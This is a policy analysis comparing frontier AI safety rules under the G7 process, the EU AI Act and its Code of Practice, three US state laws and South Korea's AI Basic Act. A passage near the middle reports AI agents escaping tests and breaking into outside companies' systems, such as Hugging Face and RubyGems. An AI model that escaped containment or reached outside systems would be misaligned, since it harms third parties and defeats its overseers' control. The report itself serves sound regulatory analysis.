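The Seoul promises are easier to check in one respect, because a safety framework is either public or not. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the frameworks of twelve companies, at a time when 20 companies had signed the promises. It scored each framework on 65 criteria from risk management in industries where failures can kill people, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

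Those percentages are not comparable with the White House scores. The White House study looked for evidence that companies had done what they promised, while Stelling and colleagues judged the quality of the plans against a standard the companies had never agreed to meet. A company could therefore keep its basic Seoul promise to publish a framework and still score badly. It could also score well and then ignore its framework to release a profitable model.

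Checking whether companies follow their frameworks is harder, partly because of when they publish their results. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* found that OpenAI's framework set no precise date for publishing its risk scores. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, eight days before the Seoul announcement, and published its system card almost three months later. It published the card for o1-preview on the day it released the model that September. Even same-day publication gives outsiders no chance to compare a model with the company's thresholds before the public can use it.

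## Binding duties in the European Union

Under the European Union's AI Act, the AI Office can demand test results that a developer might otherwise publish months after a release, and can fine a developer that has none. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. National authorities enforce much of the Act, but only the Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models.

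The rules cover any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, offering the model as a download, a cloud service or an app counts as putting it on the market. In-house use also counts if the company needs the model to provide a product or service to others, or if the model affects the rights of people in the EU. The G7 Code of Conduct leaves the status of such in-house models unclear.

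The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also give a rough threshold for when a company that modifies another firm's model, for example by fine-tuning it, becomes the provider of a new model. The modification must use more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Neither the G7 nor the Japanese ministries give a figure.

### What every provider has to do

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53* gives every provider four duties:

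- keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to the authorities on request
- give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for owners who have opted out of data mining
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template

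Only the summary of the training data has to be public. The G7's transparency report need not describe that data, so a developer that follows both texts publishes more than either requires alone.

Providers that release a model and its weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, but they still need the copyright policy and the public summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a company must document a frontier model even if the model is open-source.

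### The threshold of 10^25 operations

The Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. These models are so capable that their failure or misuse could seriously harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and the harm could spread through the many products built on them. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each carrying out 400 trillion operations a second, would pass that threshold in about 29 days.

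Training compute measures what went into a model, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. The Act allows for error in both directions. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it explained in an FAQ on the Act that a model's autonomy or ability to use tools could be decisive. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses none. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new act of Parliament.

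The provider itself has to notify the Commission. Recital 112, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, gives it two weeks from when the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so many will know before training ends that their model will meet the threshold. The Commission then publishes a list of the models in this category.

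Providers of these models have four further duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. They have to:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks from the model's development
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

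The G7 Code covers all four subjects. The Act replaces the Code's "should" with "shall", but some of its wording is still vague, since "adequate" cybersecurity is no more precise than the Code's "appropriate" cybersecurity. Under the Act, however, the Commission can dispute a company's interpretation of the word.

### Start dates and the Digital Omnibus

| Date | What happened or will happen |
|---|---|
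| 1 August 2024 | The Act entered into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties began for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gained its powers to investigate and fine these providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |

Six days before the enforcement powers began, the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, on the website euaiact.com, lists 11 changes and notes that the EU rolled back nothing already in force. The duties on general-purpose models, which had applied for almost a year, therefore still apply. The Commission's consolidated text marks amended passages, and Articles 51 and 53 have no such marks.

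The main change for these companies is who supervises their products. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for an AI system built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group develops both. A developer that sells a chatbot based on its own model therefore deals mainly with one regulator instead of 27 national ones. The European Parliament notes some exceptions and says the Commission must give the AI Office enough staff and money.

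The Omnibus also gave some developers more time to mark AI-generated content. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the deferral covered generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 and ended on 2 December.

### The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The Act sets out duties in a few lines each, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how to meet them. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It is a separate document from the G7 Code of Conduct. It has three chapters:

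- *Transparency* contains a standard form for documenting a model.
- *Copyright* covers lawful data collection, respect for opt-outs, safeguards against infringing output and a contact point for complaints.
- *Safety and Security* contains ten commitments, and applies only to models with systemic risk.

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider "may rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate that it complies until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is an official technical standard for the law. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Know About the EU AI Code of Practice* reports that the Commission has recognised the Code as adequate for this purpose. The Code gives weaker protection than a harmonised standard, which would create a legal presumption that a provider following it complies. The Commission can take a signatory's commitments under the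 Code into account when it sets a fine, but signing does not make a company immune.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the first list. The code is sometimes confused with a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which has more than 180 signatories, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

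A company that does not sign the Code of Practice has the same legal duties as one that does, and must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. In practice the Code is still the benchmark. The Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with it and explain the gaps, and has warned them to expect more questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the AI Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that officials expect a company either to have signed or to comply with the three chapters another way. Meta, which did not sign, therefore still has to do the compliance work, as does xAI on transparency and copyright.

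### From identifying a risk to deciding on a release

Safety frameworks began as a voluntary practice. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The Act does not mention safety frameworks, but signatories of the safety chapter must write one and follow it. They must finish it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before the model goes on the EU market. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy.

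For the model in the earlier example, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, the developer first *identifies* risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also search for others, such as threats to fundamental rights. For each risk, it writes scenarios, such as one in which criminals use the model to attack hospitals.

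Next the developer *analyses* the risk by testing the model, studying how an attack could unfold and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless the developer looked for some and found none, or the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. Both exceptions are narrower than the G7's qualifier "as appropriate".

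The developer then compares the results with *acceptance criteria* in its framework. These divide each of the four main risks into tiers, which the developer must define by measurable capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. One tier might begin where a model can break into a well-defended network, as in the Seoul example. The developer also needs a safety margin, because tests can miss a capability and safeguards can fail.

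The developer bases its *decision* on this comparison and may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market, and then assess the risks again before proceeding. The G7 Code does not expressly include that second assessment. By release, the developer gives the AI Office a model report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. The public may see only a summary of the framework and the report, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

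Commitment 8 is about who inside the company does all this. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses its three measures. Measure 8.1 has four responsibilities, which the company must assign and describe in its framework:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages risk | A committee of the board |
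| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to incidents | The executives in charge of research and products |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking on their work | A chief risk officer who does not run those activities |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the system works | Internal or external auditors |

If the flaw-finding model is late and a rival is about to launch, the head of products has a reason to interpret the test results favorably. A risk officer who is not responsible for the launch date can object, and an auditor can tell the board if managers ignored the objection. Measure 8.2 requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires it to promote a healthy attitude to risk, which includes letting employees challenge decisions without retaliation. Commitment 8 provides an internal check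 that the Japanese guidelines lack when one company is both developer and provider.

The AI Office does not approve a release in advance, and the developer chooses its own tiers, as it does under the Seoul commitments. It could therefore set a tier lenient enough to release the flaw-finding model. But it has to justify the tier to officials who have the full documents and can test the model. The Commission can also order the developer to reduce a risk that the developer considers acceptable, a power that nobody has under the Seoul commitments.

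### How the G7 texts relate to EU law

The Act does not incorporate the G7 texts, and none of its articles mentions the G7, the Hiroshima Process or the Code of Conduct. A company gains no legal protection in the EU by following the Code of Conduct, and a report under the Reporting Framework does not count as compliance with any commitment in the Code of Practice. Changes to the G7's eleven actions would not alter EU duties.

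The Act stands on its own as law, but it has two indirect links to the G7's political texts. Recital 110 copies the G7's list of risks without naming the G7. Article 56 requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account when it arranges codes of practice, so the office may borrow from the G7 but does not have to. When the G7 leaders published their texts in October 2023, the Commission welcomed them as an international complement to the binding rules the EU was then negotiating.

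### The CeSIA mapping

The best measure of their overlap in content is a June 2026 comparison by the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) grades how closely the questions in version 2.0 of the Reporting Framework match the requirements of the AI Act and the Code of Practice. It reports that 80% of the questions refer to requirements covered by the EU rules and that 58% "of these" have strong or partial alignment.

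The second figure is a share of the first, so about 46% of all the questions have a strong or partial match in EU law. Roughly a third touch on a subject that EU law covers but match it less closely, and a fifth have no counterpart. The share of strong matches alone must be lower than 46% if any of the matches are partial. Ségerie and Salter's phrase "substantial overlap" fairly describes the subjects covered but somewhat overstates how closely the requirements match.

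The mapping also shows only how much of the questionnaire EU law covers, not how much of EU law the questionnaire leaves out, because it starts from the questionnaire. A comparison of the underlying texts shows gaps on both sides. The G7 process has no duty to notify a regulator when a model passes a threshold, no template for a summary of training data and no rule against releasing a model whose risks are unacceptable. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have no equivalent of the G7's requests to prioritise climate and health, fund safety research or support digital literacy.

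An EU duty would be stricter than a question in the Hiroshima questionnaire even if the two covered exactly the same subject. A company that has no outsiders test its models can say so and still complete the questionnaire. A signatory of the Code of Practice that gives the AI Office the same answer without a valid exception has broken its commitment and may have breached Article 55. The EU rules set a minimum, and the AI Office can check a company's description against the model.

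Ségerie and Salter draw a more modest and better supported conclusion, that a company can reuse evidence from its EU compliance work in a G7 report. Doing so saves effort and makes public some of what the AI Office sees in private. Using a G7 report for EU compliance is harder, because answers written for the public will rarely contain the detail officials need to judge a model.

### The Commission's powers and first requests

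Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the Commission's powers by article:

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Order a provider to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

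The percentage sets the maximum fine for any company with a turnover above €500 million, which includes most of the leading developers. The 7% given in some guides, including the Cloud Security Alliance's, is the maximum for prohibited practices such as manipulative AI. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model. Before issuing an order, it normally holds talks in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission can make binding. A further regulation, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, has set the procedure for evaluations and fines since 10 August.

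Few people are available to use these powers. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). A panel of 60 independent experts advises it, the European Commission announced in June (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. According to Cornelißen, more than 30 providers received requests, most of which were not already in informal contact with the office. Some requests concerned safety and security, and others concerned copyright and transparency.

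Accidents during testing soon presented harder cases. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had negotiated the Act for the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the hack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高雅, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission later admitted OpenAI had not filed a required report on an earlier escape in May, which affected the software library RubyGems. Anthropic and Google disclosed that their models had entered outside companies' systems during tests.

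In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission did not name the companies, but the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Both companies faced the inquiry even though they had signed the Code of Practice. The Commission had so far only demanded information, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, whom Soares quotes, wrote that such requests "on their own are not enough to enforce the AI Act".

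### Whether the Act reaches a model in testing

The investigations depend on whether the Act covers models still in testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that companies use only for such work. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment of sale, and that experts have reached no clear consensus on models still in testing. On the narrowest reading, the Act does not cover an agent that escapes from a laboratory and attacks a real company, because the agent was not on the market.

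The Commission disagrees, and told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Article 55 supports this reading because it requires providers to reduce risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. The reference to development would mean little if the duties began only at release.

The Commission's case is strongest when the escaped agent runs on a model the company already sells, or on a later version of it, and weakest when the company never releases the model. Even if the Commission is right, the remedies are a problem, because a model that was never on the market cannot be withdrawn from it. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators could instead require a developer to restrict a model's internet access until it fixes the fault.

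### The dispute over cost and clarity

Companies complained about unclear rules before enforcement began, and Meta gave this as a reason for not signing the Code of Practice. Industry and several governments also argued that companies could not show compliance because technical standards were late. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* describes the Omnibus as the Commission's response. The argument about late standards is stronger for high-risk systems than for general-purpose models, whose providers have had the Code of Practice since before their duties began.

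It applies to some extent to frontier developers too. A company that sets its own risk tiers cannot be sure the Commission will accept them until officials review them. The Commission's report on Commitment 8 appeared more than 15 months after the Code of Practice, when companies had already been subject to enforcement for almost three months. The report concentrates on measure 8.1 because "the need for clarification is greatest" there.

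The most useful evidence on the cost of compliance predates the code's final text. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft's safety measures with leading companies' public documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. The largest developers had already promised or begun much of what the draft required, so their extra cost may be modest. However, a passage in a policy is weaker evidence than a practice that officials can inspect, and a smaller company that crosses the compute threshold for the first time would have to build most of these measures from scratch.

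## Binding duties in American states and South Korea

Any company whose model crosses the EU's compute threshold has much the same duties, regardless of its size. California, New York and Illinois reserve most of their duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. South Korea uses compute but not revenue to decide which models need safety measures. Its largest fine would hardly matter to a frontier developer.

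### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. This threshold is ten times the EU figure. A company that trains such a model is a "frontier developer", and it is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

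| Subject | Every frontier developer | Additional duties of a large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Publish one and comply with it |
| Transparency report | Basic facts, such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| In-house use of models | None | Regular risk summaries for the state's Office of Emergency Services |
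| Serious incidents | Report them to the state | None |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation, and no contracts that silence them | An anonymous reporting channel inside the company |

The civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large developers. A smaller developer that releases a frontier model without a transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under the Act.

The framework and the risk summaries cover only "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The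 Act therefore does not cover several of the G7's seven groups of risk, including bias, privacy and disinformation.

The definition of catastrophic risk is narrower for cyberattacks than for weapons, where expert-level help to a human is enough. If criminals direct each step while the flaw-finding model from the earlier examples attacks hospitals, the risk arguably does not count as catastrophic, because people are supervising the attack. It would count if the model ran the attack alone and the harm was large enough.

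### What a large developer publishes and reports

A large developer must describe in its *framework* how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and risk reviews before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The Act does not set the thresholds or forbid the release of a model that crosses one. A developer could probably satisfy the clause on outside assessors by explaining that it rarely uses them.

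But a developer has to follow the framework it writes. If the framework rules out releasing a model above a certain threshold, and the developer does so anyway, the attorney general can sue. This gives legal force to the kind of promise companies made voluntarily at Seoul. A developer can still change its framework, and it has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. It could relax a threshold, release the model and explain the change a few weeks later.

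Developers must publish the *transparency report* by the time they release the model, and a system card with the same information is enough. A large developer that published the report's required summaries months after releasing a frontier model, as OpenAI did with the system card for GPT-4o, would now be breaking California law. The report need not cover training data, which the EU requires every provider to summarise publicly.

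SB 53 is clearer than the G7 Code or the EU's AI Act about models that stay in-house. The framework must cover the risks of using them, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders may never learn what they contain.

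Developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless a statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

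### Protection for employees, and the limits of enforcement

Outsiders would struggle to discover that a company had ignored its framework, so detection depends largely on its staff. SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The Act does not mention journalists. An engineer on another team who notices the same danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

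An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and ask a court to stop it quickly. If the employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large companies must also give anyone who reports anonymously monthly updates on the investigation, and must show the reports to directors every quarter, except for any director whom a report accuses.

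Only California's attorney general can seek the civil penalty under SB 53. The maximum penalty is small compared with the EU's, which is never below €15 million. The European Commission can also test a model or order its withdrawal, powers that no California official has. A company that publishes a weak framework and follows it carefully faces little risk of a penalty under SB 53.

### Whether the G7 Code counts as an international standard

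The first of the ten subjects is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into the framework. The Act does not define these terms. "International standards" usually means technical documents, and that meaning would exclude the G7 Code of Conduct.

Another passage supports this narrower reading. When California's Department of Technology reviews the Act's definitions, it must consider thresholds in "international standards or federal law, guidance, or regulations". The legislators apparently expected standards to contain thresholds, and they listed guidance separately. The Code has no thresholds and looks more like guidance. But "industry-consensus best practices" is a loose phrase, and a developer could fairly count the Code among them because leading companies have endorsed it or joined the Partners' Community.

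Most likely, a developer may cite the Code but does not have to. The classification makes little practical difference, because the Act only requires the developer to describe its approach to standards and does not specify which ones to adopt.

What a company writes about the Code matters more. If a company commits in its framework to having independent testers examine every frontier model, in line with the Code's first action, it has to have those tests done. The attorney general could sue if it skipped them or falsely claimed to have done them. A general statement that the company "supports the Hiroshima Process" would be almost impossible to enforce. Parts of the Code can therefore become binding in California if developers write them into their frameworks as specific commitments. The same applies in New York and Illinois, which copied the clause.

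### What New York and Illinois do differently

New York passed the first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, then replaced nearly all of it with text modelled on California's. The new version (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical, but only New York requires the framework to describe the developer's methods "in detail".

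Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three states use the same compute and revenue thresholds.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Registration of large developers | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
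| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None | Yes |
| Schedule for summaries on in-house use | Developer chooses | Office has to agree | Agency has to agree |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |

Both newer laws also shorten the deadline for reporting a serious incident, from 15 days to 72 hours.

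In New York, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The statement names the company's contacts and main owners, meaning everyone with a stake of at least 5% if the company is private. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of its unpaid share of the cost of running the disclosure system. That is a small sum for a firm with revenue above $500 million, but anyone could see that the firm was missing from the public list of registered developers.

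According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services has opened registration, and Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. The office can also write rules requiring developers to report or publish more, for instance by submitting their frameworks or providing more information after an incident. New York can therefore add requirements without a new act, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions.

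### The Illinois audit

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois has to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have experience working with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The developer has to show the auditor unredacted documents but can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

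The auditor reports on whether the developer substantially complied, where it departed from the rules and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends officials a redacted copy. Even if officials ask for access to the report, the Act lets the developer redact whatever it could redact for publication.

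Under the G7 Code and SB 53, outsiders mostly have to take the company's word. The audit addresses this problem, but the auditor checks whether the company complies with the Act, including whether it follows its own framework, and does not have to decide whether the model is safe. A company with lenient thresholds could pass every year. The EU's approach is stronger on this point because EU officials can dispute the thresholds.

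California's SB 53 already includes the anonymous whistleblower channel, monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors found in the Illinois act, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes these as going beyond California. California's protection is stronger as written, because the Illinois act lacks SB 53's rules on legal fees, court orders and the burden of proof, and creates no private right to sue. Illinois employees may still be able to use the state's general Whistleblower Act.

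### Where federal pre-emption stands

In the United States, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law under a rule called pre-emption. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law that overrides these three acts. The main federal attempts to override them have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

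President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is pre-empted where it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law.

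An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but lawsuits and the threat of losing money can still pressure a state. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. The original act was broader than SB 53, so what happened to it is weak evidence of what will happen to the frontier laws.

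The most relevant bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July, and its co-sponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported that the bill grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. It would require model cards, risk frameworks, audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size. It would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state acts. States could still apply their general laws, protect minors, regulate companies that deploy AI and set conditions for their own purchases.

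The sponsors' position on pre-emption has shifted. In June, Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 19 November, Trahan instead called for "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people better than the federal one. This test would be hard to apply to a state law that was stricter than the federal one on incident reports but weaker on audits, unless courts compared the laws one provision at a time.

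Congress has been slow to act. By September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). That makes a federal minimum standard more likely than a ban on state rules, though a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

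### The case for one federal standard

Technology companies argue that a model is the same product in every state and should face one set of rules. They say that different rules cost money without making the model safer, and that start-ups are less able than large companies to afford lawyers in several states. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors similarly want uniform standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules and give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

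The states reply that Congress has had its chance to legislate. When he signed SB 53, Newsom defended California's role in shaping policy "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The dispute is not close to being settled. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and EPIC's director still held competing views at a panel in Washington in early December.

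Differences between the state laws have so far mostly meant extra paperwork for frontier developers. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three acts very similar apart from the Illinois audits and considers them an emerging national standard in practice. A company can write one framework for all three states, use the 72-hour deadline everywhere and file two registrations. There is even less reason for concern about start-ups, because companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt from most of the duties.

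The industry's argument would be stronger if many more states passed laws with different thresholds or contradictory demands. A federal agency would also have advantages over a state office, such as access to classified knowledge about weapons. Each of the three states can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. Illinois can also accept equivalent federal rules in place of its whole act, provided they include independent audits. The disagreement is over whether a federal standard should replace the strictest state rules or only the weaker ones.

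### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea has a single national law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act both promotes and regulates the AI industry. It covers AI businesses in general and applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users.

Article 32 contains the safety duties for the largest models. The enforcement decree, which fills in the Act's details, sets the compute threshold at 10^26 operations, as in the American states. It adds conditions about how advanced the technology is and how serious its risks are. When the Act took effect, officials said that no existing model met all the conditions.

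A company whose model does meet them has to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and run a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It sends the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Unlike a large developer in California, it does not have to publish a framework, so the ministry may know far more about the model than the public does.

The *labelling duty* in Article 31 applies to far more companies, because it has no compute threshold. A business that offers generative AI must tell users in advance that the product uses it and must mark the output as AI-generated. Under the decree, companies can mark ordinary output in a way that only software detects, as long as they also inform the user. Realistic fake images, sound and video need a notice that people can clearly recognise. Under the ministry's transparency guideline, for example, a chatbot can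 display the notice in its interface, while a picture that a user downloads needs its own mark. The G7 Code asks for marks only "where technically feasible".

A foreign company without an office in South Korea must appoint a *domestic representative* if it meets any one of three thresholds set by the decree: total annual revenue of 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), AI service sales of 10 billion won, or an average of a million daily users in South Korea. The representative submits the safety results to the ministry, and the foreign company is responsible if the representative breaks the Act in doing so. Japan's AI law does not require foreign companies to appoint a representative.

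The fines are the weakest part. The maximum is 30 million won, about $20,000, for failing to tell users in advance about generative AI, failing to appoint a representative or disobeying an order from the ministry. If a company neglects its safety duties, the ministry must first investigate and order it to correct the problem, and can fine it only if it disobeys. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year, so companies have not risked fines during 2026. For a large foreign developer, a public order from the ministry would probably do more harm than the fine.

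Neither the Act nor the decree cites the Hiroshima Process, although South Korea belongs to its Friends Group. The ministry's guidelines are not law, so a reference to the G7 Code there would not bind a Korean developer. The Korean rules and the Code still overlap considerably, since both cover risk assessment, incident monitoring and labels.

### Compute alone or compute plus revenue

The EU and South Korea don't consider a developer's revenue when deciding which models need the strictest safety measures. The EU relies mainly on compute, while South Korea combines compute with the other conditions in its decree. The American states base their basic duties on compute alone and the rest on both compute and revenue.

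One company has $2 billion in revenue and has found an efficient way to train a model that matches the best in the world. The training used 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU's threshold. A laboratory with $40 million in revenue trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations.

| | Cheap, highly capable model | Very large model from a small laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Strictest duties only if the Commission designates the model | All duties for models with systemic risk |
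| South Korea | No Article 32 safety duties | Safety duties if the model meets the decree's other conditions |
| The three American states | No duties for this model | Basic report and incident reporting, but no framework and no civil penalty for breaching these duties |

SB 53's revenue test does not extend the law to models trained with less compute, because it applies only to companies that already meet the compute threshold. California's legislators acknowledged this gap in the bill's opening findings, where they wrote that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation might then be necessary. The gap could widen as training becomes more efficient. For example, developers can use distillation to train a small model on the output of a larger one, and SB 53 does not make clear whether the compute used for the larger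 model counts towards the small model's total.

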